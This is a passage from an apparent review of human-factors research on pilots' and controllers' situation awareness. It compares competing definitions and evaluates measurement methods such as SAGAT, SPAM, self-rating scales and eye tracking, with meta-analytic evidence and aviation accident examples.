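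Pew goes further in Garland and Endsley's volume. His list of what a person must be aware of includes a prioritised list of current goals and the goal, subgoal and task now being pursued. Goals are then part of what the pilot knows, as well as an influence on it. This fits the Detroit case fairly well, because the crew lost track of their intention to finish the checklist before they were wrong about the wind or the wing. Endsley's 1988 definition refers to elements in the environment, and an unfinished intention does not fit easily among them, though she could include the status of the checklist among the changing facts a crew should know.

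Adams, Tenney and Pew considered goals but did not include them in the cycle, so a reader who relies only on their circular diagram will miss the goals.

### Measuring one side without the other

If knowledge and exploration each determine the other, it may seem impossible to measure either one alone. Uhlarik and Comerford say that the approach doesn't suggest how to measure the product or the process. This criticism is too harsh if applied to all of the group's work, since their 1992 report was about measurement.

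In that report, Tenney and colleagues describe experimental tasks and probes for assessing the cognitive processes that underlie situation awareness. They also propose scenarios that strain awareness by making extra demands on attention, and explore computer models of human performance to supplement the results. They work through two possible applications, displays with a wide field of view and the management of faults in aircraft systems.

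An experimenter who accepts that state and process form one cycle can still focus on measuring one of them. Questions about the situation and tests of recall mostly show what pilots know, while records of the information they seek, or of how they resume a task after an interruption, mostly show how they keep that knowledge current.

None of these measures completely isolates what it is meant to measure. A pilot who asks for the flap setting may have forgotten it or may have begun to suspect that it is wrong, and the request looks the same in the record in either case. A query can also change what it measures. If a researcher had paused a simulation of the Detroit taxi and asked where the flaps were, the crew would probably have gone back to the checklist.

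Pew thinks researchers worry too much about disturbances of this kind. Most experiments compare one display or procedure with another, and if the questions disturb both groups equally, the difference between the groups is still informative. He makes an exception for cases where the questions disturb one group more than the other. This defence works for choosing between two displays, but it would not help an employer who wants to know whether a particular pilot will remember the flaps without being prompted.

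Experimenters can test situation awareness without questioning pilots by building the test into the flight. Pew describes a 1994 study of navigation displays by Busquets and colleagues, in which a second aircraft appeared to be landing on a parallel runway, then swerved towards the runway the participating pilot was about to use. The researchers timed the pilot's evasive action. They also blanked the displays, shifted the aircraft off its path, and measured how well pilots returned to it once the displays were restored. The researchers found differences between the displays with both methods.

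Pew regards the time a pilot takes to evade another aircraft as very clearly a measure of the pilot's awareness of the surrounding traffic. The test is realistic, but the time includes noticing the other aircraft, understanding where it is heading, choosing a manoeuvre and carrying it out. Because the time covers one full turn of the cycle plus a decision, it does not show which part was slow. A slow pilot may have been unaware of the traffic or may have hesitated.

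Knowledge and exploration influence each other, but researchers can still measure each one separately at a given moment. They can score what a pilot knows at 10:42 without recording how the pilot found out, and they can record where the pilot looked without asking anything. Endsley's practice of scoring knowledge by itself is therefore compatible with the theory of the cycle. So is recording exploration by itself, provided that nobody mistakes the record for the state of the whole cycle, which also includes knowledge.

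The cycle theory implies that, among pilots who know the same things now, those who explore better should be the first to discover the next failure. Researchers could test this by matching pilots on their answers to questions about the situation, recording what they look at or ask for, and then introducing a fault. If exploration didn't help predict which of the matched pilots found the fault first, the second reading of awareness would have little practical use, however well it describes what happened in the cockpit at Detroit.

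## Which definition the other theories adopt

Other researchers have separated knowledge from activity in different ways, and a few have tried not to separate them. In *Can SA Be Defined?*, Cynthia Dominguez (1994) collected fifteen published definitions for the US Air Force. They variously described awareness as knowledge, perception or an ability. She rejected "ability" because a capable pilot who is tired or out of practice may still lose track of what is happening on a particular flight. Her own definition includes both process and product. In it, the pilot extracts information, combines it with earlier knowledge into a mental picture, and uses that picture to direct further perception and anticipate events.

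That definition is broad enough to include most of what researchers study. But it doesn't settle whether the pilot with the stuck gauge had situation awareness, since the pilot went through the process and ended up with a poor product. Most other theorists are more specific about whether they mean the process or the product.

### Knowledge that assessment keeps up to date

Martin Fracker's *A Theory of Situation Assessment* (1988) separates situation awareness from situation assessment much as Endsley does. It defines situation awareness as "the knowledge that results when attention is allocated" to a zone of interest at some level of abstraction. A pilot's zone of interest might be his own aircraft, his flight of several aircraft, or the whole battle. The levels of abstraction run from mission goals down to momentary states, such as speed and fuel pressure. Because this knowledge depends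 on where the pilot directs his attention, he can know much about the enemy's goals while knowing little about his own fuel.

Fracker defines situation awareness as a state and models situation assessment separately. In his model, the pilot samples data from the environment and matches them to schemata in long-term memory. A matching schema fills in details the pilot hasn't looked at and guides where he looks next. If nothing matches, he has to take in more data, bring several possible schemata to mind and combine them, which puts a much heavier load on working memory. The model also explains some mistakes, because recent events can prime a schema so strongly that the pilot accepts a partial match. This may be how the windshear alert misled the crew at Detroit.

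Fracker would accept answers to questions as evidence of situation awareness, but only under certain conditions. In *Measures of Situation Awareness* (1991), he says a valid measure should capture what operators know in the moment, not what they could work out at leisure. He compares this to the difference between battlefield and armchair generals. Scores should also fall when operators have to spread their attention over a larger or more complex situation. When assessment gets harder, either scores should fall or operators' effort should rise. This last condition is useful only if researchers measure effort separately, because otherwise they could explain any score that didn't fall by supposing that operators had tried harder.

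Fracker may have defined situation awareness in two ways. In *Measures of Situation Awareness*, he defines it as what operators know. An archived encyclopedia entry on situation awareness credits him with another definition from 1991, in which awareness is the process of combining new information with existing knowledge and includes the decisions that follow.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods are harder to classify. The same entry gives their 1991 definition as the "accessibility of a comprehensive and coherent situation representation", which the results of recurrent situation assessments continually update. This definition separates the representation, which is a state, from the assessments, which are a process. Continual updating doesn't turn the representation into a process, although some later writers put Sarter and Woods's 1995 account on the process side because it stresses such updating.

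The unusual word in the definition is "accessibility", which means that a pilot can be aware of a fact without thinking about it, as long as the pilot can retrieve it. This is close to Adams and Pew's idea that knowledge comes to mind with varying ease, and it affects what counts as evidence of awareness. In *Situation awareness - A critical but ill-defined phenomenon* (1991), Sarter and Woods call for researchers to stage complex, changing situations and to probe, with as little intrusion as possible, how well and how rapidly pilots retrieve and integrate information. Uhlarik and Comerford associate that paper with one method in which a confederate of the experimenter talks with the pilot about the flight. The confederate can find out what the pilot knows without stopping the simulation, but the questions may give away the answers.

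Sarter and Woods also doubted that anyone could make a general list of what situation awareness contains. Dominguez reports their argument that information vital in one flight may hardly matter in another. A test with a fixed list of questions could therefore mark a pilot down for sensibly ignoring information that hardly mattered on that flight.

### Accounts that reject the choice

Smith and Hancock (1995), in *Situation Awareness is Adaptive, Externally-directed Consciousness*, call the division between knowledge and process "artificial and contentious". The title is also their definition of situation awareness. As Uhlarik and Comerford explain it, "adaptive" means that operators use knowledge and behaviour to reach their goals under current constraints. "Externally directed" means that the goal lies in the environment and not in the operator's head. "Consciousness" is the part of an operator's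 knowledge-generating behaviour that the operator can deliberately control.

Smith and Hancock place awareness at the centre of the perceptual cycle and call it the "invariant", meaning something that stays the same while the particulars change. For example, the distance an air traffic controller must keep between aircraft stays the same as they move, and it determines what the controller has to find out and do. Smith and Hancock's own example is a "risk space" for airline flying, which organises airspace information according to what a crew must do to fly safely and efficiently.

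Their definition is not exclusively of a state or a process, but it leans towards process in places. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, in *State-of-Science*, quote them describing awareness as "a generative process of knowledge creation". Under this definition, the best evidence of awareness is competent action towards the task's goal, particularly in an unfamiliar situation. Uhlarik and Comerford take this to mean that an evaluator should consider the operator's competence as well as the current situation. Competence can include standing knowledge, which Endsley leaves out, such as the rules for flying on instruments. Uhlarik and Comerford object that competent performance may also come from automation or coincidence.

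Jonas Lundberg keeps state and process separate without choosing either as the definition. In *Situation awareness systems, states and processes*, he divides a state of awareness into objects, the frame that defines the kind of situation, the implications of the objects within that frame, and an "event horizon" of plans and expected developments. He illustrates these with recordings from a Swedish air traffic control simulator, where a tower controller wearing eye-tracking glasses cleared an aircraft to land.

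The controller looked from the aircraft's radar label to the wind display and then to the runway, read the wind to the pilot, and gave the clearance while still scanning the runway. The label, the wind and the runway were the objects, and an ordinary landing was the frame. The empty runway implied that the aircraft could land, and the landing, two minutes ahead, was on the event horizon. The controller's scanning was the process. The system was the controller, the displays and the pilot, who read the wind back.

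Lundberg accepts gaze, speech and the record of the displays as evidence, and they work best together. Eye-tracking shows that the controller looked at the wind display, and the spoken report shows that the controller took in the reading. But Lundberg chose these excerpts because they were short and clear, and the controller knew roughly what the scenario would involve. The excerpts show how to apply his framework but don't test whether it is better than another.

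### Knowledge kept outside the head

Stanton and colleagues still treat awareness mainly as knowledge, but they attribute it to a whole system rather than to one person. Their 2006 definition begins with "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which is a state, and adds the use of appropriate knowledge, which is an activity. People may hold that knowledge, or devices may capture it. In an aircraft, the system includes the crew, the instruments and the autopilot, and awareness emerges from the interactions among them, which the authors call transactions. People in the system can have different pictures of the situation as long as those pictures are compatible. Researchers use communication logs, transcripts and interviews to trace what knowledge each person or device contributed and when it passed to another.

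Stanton and colleagues take their best example from Edwin Hutchins's study of an airliner's approach to landing. The crew has to slow the plane from 245 knots to 227, then 177, 152 and 128, and change the flaps or slats on the wings at each step. The right speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the pilots look them up in a booklet and mark them on the airspeed dial with movable pointers called speed bugs. They then don't need to remember the numbers and probably couldn't recite them. Stanton and colleagues ask whether this means the pilots have poor situation awareness.

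*Is Situation Awareness All in the Mind*, a paper on the distributed view, distinguishes a psychological approach that places awareness in people's minds from an engineering approach that places it in the objects they use. The distributed view places it in the interaction between people and objects. In a cockpit, for example, the pilots know which flap setting comes next, pointers on the airspeed dial mark the speed that goes with it, and the aircraft slows safely only when the pilots use both. Proponents of this view don't claim that the dial alone is aware of the speeds in the way a pilot might be.

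Chiappe, Strybel and Vu (2015), in *A Situated Approach to the Understanding of Dynamic Situations*, take a position between this and Endsley's. They distinguish two types of awareness, one in which the operator stores the information itself and another in which the operator leaves it in the world but remembers where it is and can find it quickly. Lundberg's recordings include a good example of the second type, in which a controller at 10:43 planned a departure for 10:53 and wrote the time on a flight strip, the slip that carries a flight's details.

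*A Situated Approach to Situation Awareness (SA)*, a summary from California State University, Long Beach, presents the situated theory as an addition to Endsley's model. The theory replaces a detailed internal picture with general schemata of what is where. Knowing where a fact is displayed is still knowledge, so Chiappe and colleagues also define awareness largely as a state, though one that is of little use without the display. Their definition implies that a quick, correct answer read from the screen should count as evidence of awareness.

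| Account | What situation awareness is | State or process | Evidence that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley | Knowledge of the elements, their meaning and their near future | State | Correct answers about the situation |
| Adams, Tenney and Pew | The active schema, or the whole perceptual cycle | Both | Answers, and records of exploration |
| Fracker | Knowledge that results from attending to a zone of interest | State | Answers in the moment that worsen as attention spreads or assessment gets harder |
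| Sarter and Woods | An accessible picture that repeated assessments update | State, with stress on access | How well and how fast pilots retrieve and combine information |
| Smith and Hancock | Adaptive, externally directed consciousness | Neither exclusively | Competent action towards the task's goals, including in new situations |
| Stanton and colleagues | A system's active knowledge for a task, and its use | Both, in a system | Logs, transcripts and interviews that trace information |
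| Lundberg | States that arise from exploring a situation through a system | Both, described separately | Combined records of gaze, speech and displays |
| Chiappe and colleagues | Facts in memory, or knowledge of where to find them quickly | State, with access to the world | Quick, correct answers with the display available |

### An altitude the controller cannot recall

Suppose a supervisor asks an air traffic controller for the altitude of one of a dozen aircraft. The controller can't recall it but finds it on the screen in a second, which is normal. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies book on human factors in air traffic control, lists the radar display and the flight strips among a controller's sources of new information. A remembered altitude may also be out of date.

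By Endsley's definition, the controller is not aware of the altitude. The same is true by Fracker's definition if we mean the number itself, which belongs to his lowest level of abstraction, but the controller may well know something at a higher level, such as that the aircraft is safely clear of all the others. For Adams, Tenney and Pew, the altitude is not part of the product, but a description of the whole cycle would include the controller's readiness to look for it.

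Chiappe and colleagues would say that the controller is aware in their second sense, which requires knowing where the altitude is and being able to get it quickly. A controller who had to hunt through several menus would not qualify. Stanton and colleagues would say that the controller and the display together have the awareness the task needs, since the display shows the number and the controller knows what it means. Lundberg can answer both that the altitude is available in the system and that it is missing from the controller's own state until the controller looks.

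Sarter and Woods's definition leaves unclear whether the controller is aware of the altitude. The controller is unaware of it if the "situation representation" has to be in the mind, but aware if reading a familiar display counts as accessing that representation. Sarter and Woods's interest in rapid retrieval gives the second reading some support. For Smith and Hancock, failure to recall the altitude proves little either way. They care more about whether the controller looks it up when the task requires it, for example before clearing another aircraft to climb through that altitude.

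These writers could all agree on what the controller remembers, what the screen shows and how long it takes to read. If the screen goes blank, a controller who was aware according to Chiappe and colleagues no longer is, although nothing has changed in the controller's head. This fairly describes the controller's predicament, even if it sounds odd.

A worse problem arises if the screen keeps working and the aircraft starts to descend without permission. The controller could still read the altitude in a second but has no particular reason to look. Flight 006 was a similar case. The captain certainly knew where his attitude display was, so if awareness required only knowing where to find a fact and being able to read it quickly, he would have been aware of the bank throughout the roll. Chiappe and colleagues could avoid this result by also requiring the operator to know when to look. This would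 be sensible, but it brings back much of what Endsley wants operators to have in their heads, because a person needs some current knowledge of the situation to judge when a reading might have changed.

### Whether awareness somewhere in the system is enough

In her 2015 article, Endsley rejects the idea that equipment can be aware: "Inanimate objects do not have 'awareness' of the situation or of anything else."

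Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that many people find the idea difficult, and defend it by citing Hutchins's work on distributed cognition, which describes a whole cockpit as remembering and calculating. They also argue that studying individuals can miss the cause of a failure. In the crash of Air France Flight 447, ice blocked the aircraft's three pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not understand why or what the aircraft was doing. After inappropriate control inputs, it stalled and fell into the ocean. Stanton and colleagues say that the system lost situation awareness, beginning when the tubes sent false data to the cockpit. They suspect that people prefer to say the pilot flying lost it because they want a person to blame.

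Their warning about blame is useful, but it doesn't require attributing awareness to the tubes. Endsley can say that the tubes gave false readings, that the autopilot disconnected as a result, and that the crew therefore lacked knowledge they needed. This account traces the failure through the same equipment, and her model already includes equipment design among the factors that affect awareness. A researcher who only questions pilots will find gaps only in pilots, which is a reason to examine the equipment too, whether or not the researcher calls the information it holds awareness.

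The distributed account is also more careful than Endsley's side can make it sound. Stanton and colleagues require the right information to reach the right person or device at the right time. If it only had to exist somewhere in the system, the crew of Flight 006 would have had good awareness of the bank, because the attitude display was showing it. But the captain did not look at the display, so on the distributed account no transaction took place and the system's awareness was inadequate. The two sides would describe the same fault on that flight and could recommend the same remedy, perhaps a more noticeable warning.

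Lundberg allows systems to have awareness but makes a similar point about teams. Following Endsley's definition of team awareness, he notes that each member must have the awareness his or her own job requires, and that it isn't enough for it to be available somewhere in the team. He adds that information must at some point reach awareness and interact with human memory. The exception would be a task that a machine completes by itself. While an autopilot holds the correct altitude, nobody needs to know the altitude from moment to moment, but somebody will when the autopilot disconnects.

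### Which disputes an experiment could settle

The dispute over whether a screen can be "aware" is about words, as long as both sides agree on what the screen shows and who has read it. The same is largely true of Charles Billings's position in Garland and Endsley's volume. He calls situation awareness an abstraction that nobody can measure, but he also says that researchers can evaluate both the processes, which he calls situation assessment, and the product, an operator's state of awareness. Someone who calls that product "situation awareness" would disagree with him about little besides the name.

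Some of the theories lead to different predictions about behavior. If pilots hold their entire picture of the situation in working memory, those with greater working memory capacity should always have better awareness. Fracker expects capacity to matter less for experts, because their schemata supply much of what novices have to keep in mind. Researchers could test this by comparing the effect of capacity in the two groups. An equally strong effect in both would count against his model, however awareness is defined.

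Endsley's approach requires team members to have the same awareness of the facts their jobs share, whereas Stanton and colleagues think that people in different roles interpret even the same message differently and can work well if their interpretations are compatible. An experimenter could test this by comparing crews who read a shared instruction the same way with crews whose readings differ but don't conflict. If the first kind consistently did better, compatibility would not be enough. The experimenter would have to judge compatibility separately from the crews' performance, because otherwise Stanton and colleagues' distributed account could never fail the test. Smith and Hancock's account has the same problem if researchers infer awareness from competent behaviour and then use it to explain the competence.

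Another experiment, based on the altitude case, could compare two groups of controllers who are equally quick to find an altitude on the screen but differ in how many altitudes they can recall. During the test, one aircraft would drift from its assigned height without an alarm. If memory helps, the controllers who remember more should notice sooner, because the new number conflicts with the one they remember. If knowing where to look is enough, both groups should notice equally soon. The experimenter would have to make sure that both groups looked at the aircraft equally often, since people who remember an altitude may have checked it more recently.

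## Experiments that ask operators what they know

Researchers who test situation awareness by asking questions have to decide when to ask them. After a flight, a pilot may have forgotten what he believed at the time, and the National Academies warn that people tend to make their past thinking sound more rational than it was. During the flight, every question gives the pilot something else to do. Endsley's solution, SAGAT, is to stop a simulated flight, question the pilot and then restart it. Francis Durso and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma instead kept the task running, left the displays on and timed the answers, a method they named SPAM.

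### A SAGAT session

To prepare, the researcher interviews experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal requires and what they need to know for each decision. Endsley calls this goal-directed task analysis. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), a paper for people who test military equipment, applies it to an air traffic controller trying to prevent collisions. At the first level, the controller needs to know each aircraft's identity and position. At the second, the controller needs to understand where each pilot intends to go and how the weather affects the aircraft, and at the third, whether its course will cross another's. The researcher then turns these requirements into questions.

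Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley's volume describes the session. Operators practise with three to five freezes of the simulation, and the researcher tells them to work as they normally would and to treat the questions as secondary. The real trial runs for at least three to five minutes so they can form a picture of the situation. Then the simulation stops without warning and the displays go blank. Operators answer without talking to one another and guess if they are unsure. After a fixed time, often two minutes, the simulation resumes whether or not they have finished.

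The timing of the freezes and the choice of questions are both random. If the freezes coincided with particular events, operators would learn to prepare for them. If the questions covered only the subject of the experiment, operators would pay more attention to it and less to everything else, and the result would look like an improvement. Endsley therefore samples from the whole list each time, including questions that operators may think irrelevant. A question about nearby traffic, for example, may seem irrelevant to a pilot who doesn't know that another aircraft has just appeared.

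The researcher marks the answers against the simulator's record and allows a margin of error, for example 10 miles per hour for ground speed. For questions about what the situation means, an expert observer with access to all the information decides the correct answer. Unanswered questions count as wrong.

The following invented example shows one freeze during a flight with a fading engine.

| Level | Question | Pilot's answer | Correct answer | Mark |
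|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the altitude? | 41,000 feet | 41,000 feet | Right |
| 1 | What is the airspeed? | 240 knots | 233 knots | Right, within 10 knots |
| 1 | Which engine has the least thrust? | Number four | Number four | Right |
| 1 | How far has the control wheel turned? | Not at all | 20 degrees left | Wrong |
| 2 | Is the thrust uneven? | Yes | Yes | Right |
| 2 | What is keeping the wings level? | The aircraft's own stability | The autopilot's correction | Wrong |
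| 3 | What will happen if the autopilot disconnects now? | The aircraft will stay level | It will roll right | Wrong |

The pilot scores three out of four at the first level, one out of two at the second and none out of one at the third, a total of four out of seven. Another pilot could get the same total by answering only one of the first four questions correctly and all of the last three. That pilot would know few of the numbers but would know that the aircraft was about to roll. Researchers should therefore report each level separately. One freeze is also far too little evidence, and Endsley suggests collecting 30 to 60 answers to each question for every design under test.

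Stephen Collier and Knut Follesø describe a version for nuclear control rooms, called SACRI, in the same volume. Operators answer questions about trends, such as whether the water level in the pressuriser has risen, fallen or stayed the same. There are 105 questions, covering 35 plant parameters in the past, present and future, and a computer picks 12 at each freeze. The researchers count false alarms as well as hits, because an operator who reported a change every time would never miss one.

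In one SACRI study, six research staff dealt with simulated faults using two alarm displays, one of which sometimes stopped updating. The three best-qualified participants scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect, just before that display started updating again and 0.62 just after. Collier and Follesø suspected that two working displays gave these participants too much to take in. Three people are too few to establish this, but a designer probably wouldn't have predicted the drop in scores, and a test that only measured how quickly operators found the fault could have missed it.

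### Timing answers with the display on

Durso and colleagues tried both kinds of question in a 1995 pilot study of chess, also in Garland and Endsley's volume. An expert, an intermediate player and a novice watched games that a computer played against itself. The researchers asked 18 questions during one game while the board stayed in view, and in another game they removed the pieces before each question. They asked where a piece stood, what it was attacking or which move could produce a particular threat.

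With the board in view, the players answered nearly every question correctly, so the researchers compared how long they took. The expert was fastest and the novice slowest. When the board was empty, the researchers compared the number of correct answers, which separated the three players less clearly. The researchers concluded that timing was the better method. The evidence is slight, because there was only one player at each level and each method was used in a different game, so differences between the games may explain the result.

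Their practical reason for leaving the display on is more persuasive. They wanted to study air traffic controllers, who don't need to memorise everything on the screen and already take calls from other facilities. A researcher can ask a question by telephone without stopping the traffic. In the later form of SPAM, the operator can also postpone a question until there is time to answer it.

However, an operator's answer time depends both on what they knew when the question arrived and on how well they search for the answer, which is part of situation assessment. Suppose a supervisor asks three controllers for an aircraft's altitude. The first remembers it and answers in one second. The second has forgotten it but knows where to look, and answers in two. The third has to search the screen and takes six. By Endsley's definition, only the first was aware of the altitude, but SPAM scores all three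 by time, so the second controller scores much closer to the first than to the third.

Some chess questions also required players to work out an answer on the spot. A player who quickly finds a move that pins the black rook may just be good at chess, and may not have been thinking about the rook beforehand. SPAM therefore fits Chiappe and colleagues' definition, which includes knowing where to find a fact, better than it fits Endsley's. A researcher who wants to know how well controllers cope with their usual equipment may consider this an advantage.

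### What it means for a test to be sensitive

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis that Endsley published in 2021. She found SAGAT sensitive in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that had used it as intended, with freezes during the task, enough participants and separate results for each level or question. The figure for SPAM was 64%.

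"Sensitive" here means that test scores differed between conditions where theory predicted they would. For example, researchers might give some controllers a display that should make conflicts between aircraft easier to see. If those controllers score significantly higher, the study counts in SAGAT's favour. The figure does not mean that operators answered 85.5% of the questions correctly, or that SAGAT detects 85.5% of operators who have lost track of the situation.

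The count assumes that the predicted differences were real. If a new display doesn't help anyone, a good test should find no difference, yet that result would count against the test. Gary Reid, who worked on measuring mental workload for the US Air Force, points out in Garland and Endsley's volume that a valid measure must detect real differences and must also show none where none exist, but Endsley's percentages cover only the first requirement.

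Her method of counting is also a problem. According to Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, a study counted as a success if it had one significant result, however many of its other results were not significant. Suppose a team compares two equally good displays on ten independent questions, each with a 5% risk of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Analysing SAGAT question by question, as Endsley recommends, gives a study more chances of a false positive. This may explain some of the rise from 85.5% to 94%, although larger samples and properly timed freezes should also help.

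SPAM's lower figure is also hard to interpret because it comes largely from different studies, with different tasks and displays. A fairer comparison would test both methods with the same operators and the same manipulation.

### Thin evidence on reliability

Moens and colleagues conducted a meta-review of 14 reviews by other researchers, covering more than 477 studies and 38 tools. They sorted the tools into self-ratings, observer ratings, probes and physiological measures, and they recommend SAGAT as current best practice. In the 1990s, the National Academies had written that no measure could yet be called the gold standard.

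Most of the evidence of validity behind the recommendation comes from Endsley's own reviews. Moens and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that those reviews include more than 200 studies by many different researchers. They also suspect that the questions in published studies are better than those in everyday use. Writing good questions takes a lot of work and expert judgement, and a team can't just reuse questions from another job, so a company that writes its own quickly shouldn't expect 94%.

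There is much less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. One review looked for such evidence in five studies and found it in only two, where it was favourable but of low quality. In a study of nursing students, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people who do well on some questions also do well on others, ranged from 0.373 to 0.723. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. Moens and colleagues found no evidence on the reliability of SPAM or the variants of SAGAT. Endsley's chapter cites a study of only four participants in which scores were highly consistent across two sets of trials.

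A low alpha may be less worrying here than in a personality test. A pilot who knows the altitude doesn't necessarily know the fuel, so there's no strong reason for the answers to rise and fall together. Repeating the test is also a difficult way to check reliability, because a changed score may reflect a real change. Reid describes a volunteer who did the same laboratory task on a Friday and the following Monday, and whose workload score was much higher on the Monday, after a weekend ill in bed. Either the measure was unreliable or the work really was harder that day. Situation awareness is meant to change from minute to minute, so its scores are open to the same doubt, but that doesn't justify dismissing every inconsistency. Without better evidence, an employer has little basis for using a few SAGAT answers to rank individual pilots.

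### Why people cannot simply rate themselves

Asking operators to rate their own awareness after a task is much easier than measuring it with probes. On the best-known scale, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demands on their attention, how much attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. Most of the studies that Moens and colleagues report found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, though a few found moderate ones.

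People can't report a gap in their knowledge that they haven't noticed. If the captain of Flight 006 had rated his awareness just before he disconnected the autopilot, he would have had no reason to lower his rating because of the bank. Outcomes also affect the ratings, so someone who succeeds by luck may remember having understood everything. SART scores tend to rise with perceived workload, and self-rated awareness rises with confidence. In one study, researchers asked people questions about the situation and how sure they were of their answers. SART scores were higher when people were more confident and lower when their answers were more accurate.

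The divergence shows that the probes and ratings measure different things, but it doesn't by itself show that the probes are right and the ratings wrong. Only the probes compare a person's beliefs with the facts, though ratings are still useful as a measure of confidence. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* (Linkov and Vanžura, 2021) repeats Endsley's warning that low awareness combined with high confidence may be especially dangerous. A researcher needs both a rating and a probe to find people in that condition.

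### Whether people who know more perform better

Bakdash and colleagues (2021) collected 678 results from 77 papers that compared measured awareness with performance. The average correlation was 0.26. Squaring it shows that awareness scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with higher scores may do slightly worse.

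Endsley's meta-analysis gives more favourable figures, with average correlations of about 0.46 for SAGAT and 0.41 for SPAM. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticised these figures in 2020, when the article was already online. Endsley had averaged only the significant and nearly significant results. Her reason was that some knowledge has nothing to do with some kinds of performance, and it's true that knowing the fuel state won't help a pilot aim. But a researcher has to decide which knowledge is relevant before seeing the results. Endsley in effect used the results to decide, and so left out those that didn't support a link between knowledge and performance.

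Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the papers Endsley had used and included all 241 results that those papers gave in detail. The average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the results were below 0.46. Half of the studies had 24 participants or fewer. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.27 to count as even nearly significant by Endsley's criterion, so a typical study could not contribute anything lower to her average. The new average of 0.29 may still be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned further results without giving the numbers, usually because they weren't significant.

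The 0.29 is for measures that question operators, so self-ratings can't be the only reason the 2021 average is low. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covers 87 studies and again finds a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. Higher scores tend to go with better performance, but much less closely than Endsley's averages suggest.

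This doesn't refute her definition, since she never claimed that awareness guarantees good performance. An average score may also hide whether an operator knew the one fact that mattered, such as the bank on Flight 006. But the figures are discouraging for equipment buyers, who still have to test whether a new display that raises SAGAT scores also helps people do the job better.

### Objections to freezing the task

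One worry about blank displays is that SAGAT may only test memory. Endsley replies that pilots in her experiments could answer questions for five or six minutes after a freeze without their memories fading. Her meta-analysis also found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory capacity. The first finding shows that pilots forget little while they are answering, but a pilot may never have memorised the fuel figure because the gauge was in front of him. The second finding is a better reply, since people with more capacity should have scored higher if SAGAT were chiefly a memory test. Researchers now keep freezes to two minutes or less.

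Sarter and Woods objected that interruptions could disturb the awareness the researcher wants to measure. Endsley tested part of this objection with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four enemy aircraft. In a third of the missions, the simulation froze for two minutes. In another third, the pilots had been told to expect a freeze but none came, and in the rest they knew there would be none. The pilots shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. They were themselves shot down slightly more often when they expected a freeze that didn't come, but the difference was not significant.

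With only six pilots, this experiment could have missed a small effect, but later work supports Endsley. One review that Moens and colleagues cite found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for it. The review found some harm from SPAM in 6 of 15 studies, even though SPAM's designers left the task running partly to avoid disruption. Answering a question while controlling traffic may be harder than answering it during a pause.

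Unchanged performance doesn't prove that awareness is unchanged, because a question can remind operators of something they had overlooked. A question about the flaps might have done this at Detroit. Endsley argues that random questions about everything the job requires don't draw attention to anything in particular. Asking random questions reduces the bias, but a pilot who has to guess the angle of the control wheel still becomes aware that he doesn't know it. Moens and colleagues think researchers still need to find out whether freezes alter awareness.

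Joost de Winter and colleagues object that SAGAT misses knowledge people can use but can't put into words, and that a few snapshots are a poor record of something that keeps changing. Endsley partly answers the first objection by telling operators to guess when they are unsure, without penalty, because people normally rely on experience to fill gaps. But this gives credit to a pilot who has no idea of the airspeed and names the usual one. Guessing also doesn't reveal knowledge that shows only in action, such as a driver's sense of when to brake. Cheryl Bolstad and Thomas Hess, writing on older workers in Garland and Endsley's volume, note that ageing affects deliberate recall more than automatic retrieval. A test that requires recall could therefore make an older operator look less aware than he is on the job.

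Researchers can take more snapshots. Endsley found no ill effects from three freezes in 15 minutes, and Collier and Follesø stopped one scenario 13 times. A SAGAT record still has gaps of several minutes, so it may show that a pilot was wrong at 10:42 and right at 10:46 without showing when he found out.

Durso and colleagues also think that removing the display takes away part of what makes a controller competent. However, an experiment on drivers gives some support to Endsley's distinction between knowing something and being able to look it up. Linkov and Vanžura report that experienced drivers answered more questions correctly than inexperienced ones when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed on the screen. The inexperienced drivers could evidently find the answers in the picture if they had time to study it, but hadn't taken them in while driving, when the scene keeps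 changing. This supports blanking the display when researchers score answers by accuracy. Timing the answers might have shown a difference even with the picture left on.

Freezing is practical only in a simulator or something like one. Endsley suggests that a researcher might question one pilot while another flies the aircraft, but urges extreme caution. Another team filmed a nuclear control room, then showed the recording to people who hadn't been there, stopping it to question them. This is safe, but people watching a film may know more or less than they would if they were running the plant.

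### Right and wrong answers as evidence

A pilot who names the failing engine gets the same score whether he read the gauge, heard it from the flight engineer or guessed. This matters little to a designer comparing two displays over hundreds of answers, but it matters more to an instructor, because a pilot who relied on the engineer may miss the next failure if the engineer is busy.

Wrong answers are just as ambiguous, because a pilot who never looked at the gauge and one who read a stuck gauge both score zero. Timing the answers wouldn't reliably tell them apart, since both pilots might reply immediately.

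## Experiments that record where operators look

An eye tracker can show whether a pilot who gave a wrong answer had looked at the gauge. It uses cameras, mounted on glasses or below a screen, to measure many times a second where a person's eyes are pointing. Software picks out fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on something, and adds up the time spent on each instrument.

Researchers who define awareness as an activity can record it without eye tracking. They can hide information until an operator asks for it and log each request, or have operators think aloud and analyse what they say. They can also check radio and intercom recordings to see who told whom about a problem, and when. Eye tracking has the advantage of running continuously and giving the operator nothing extra to do.

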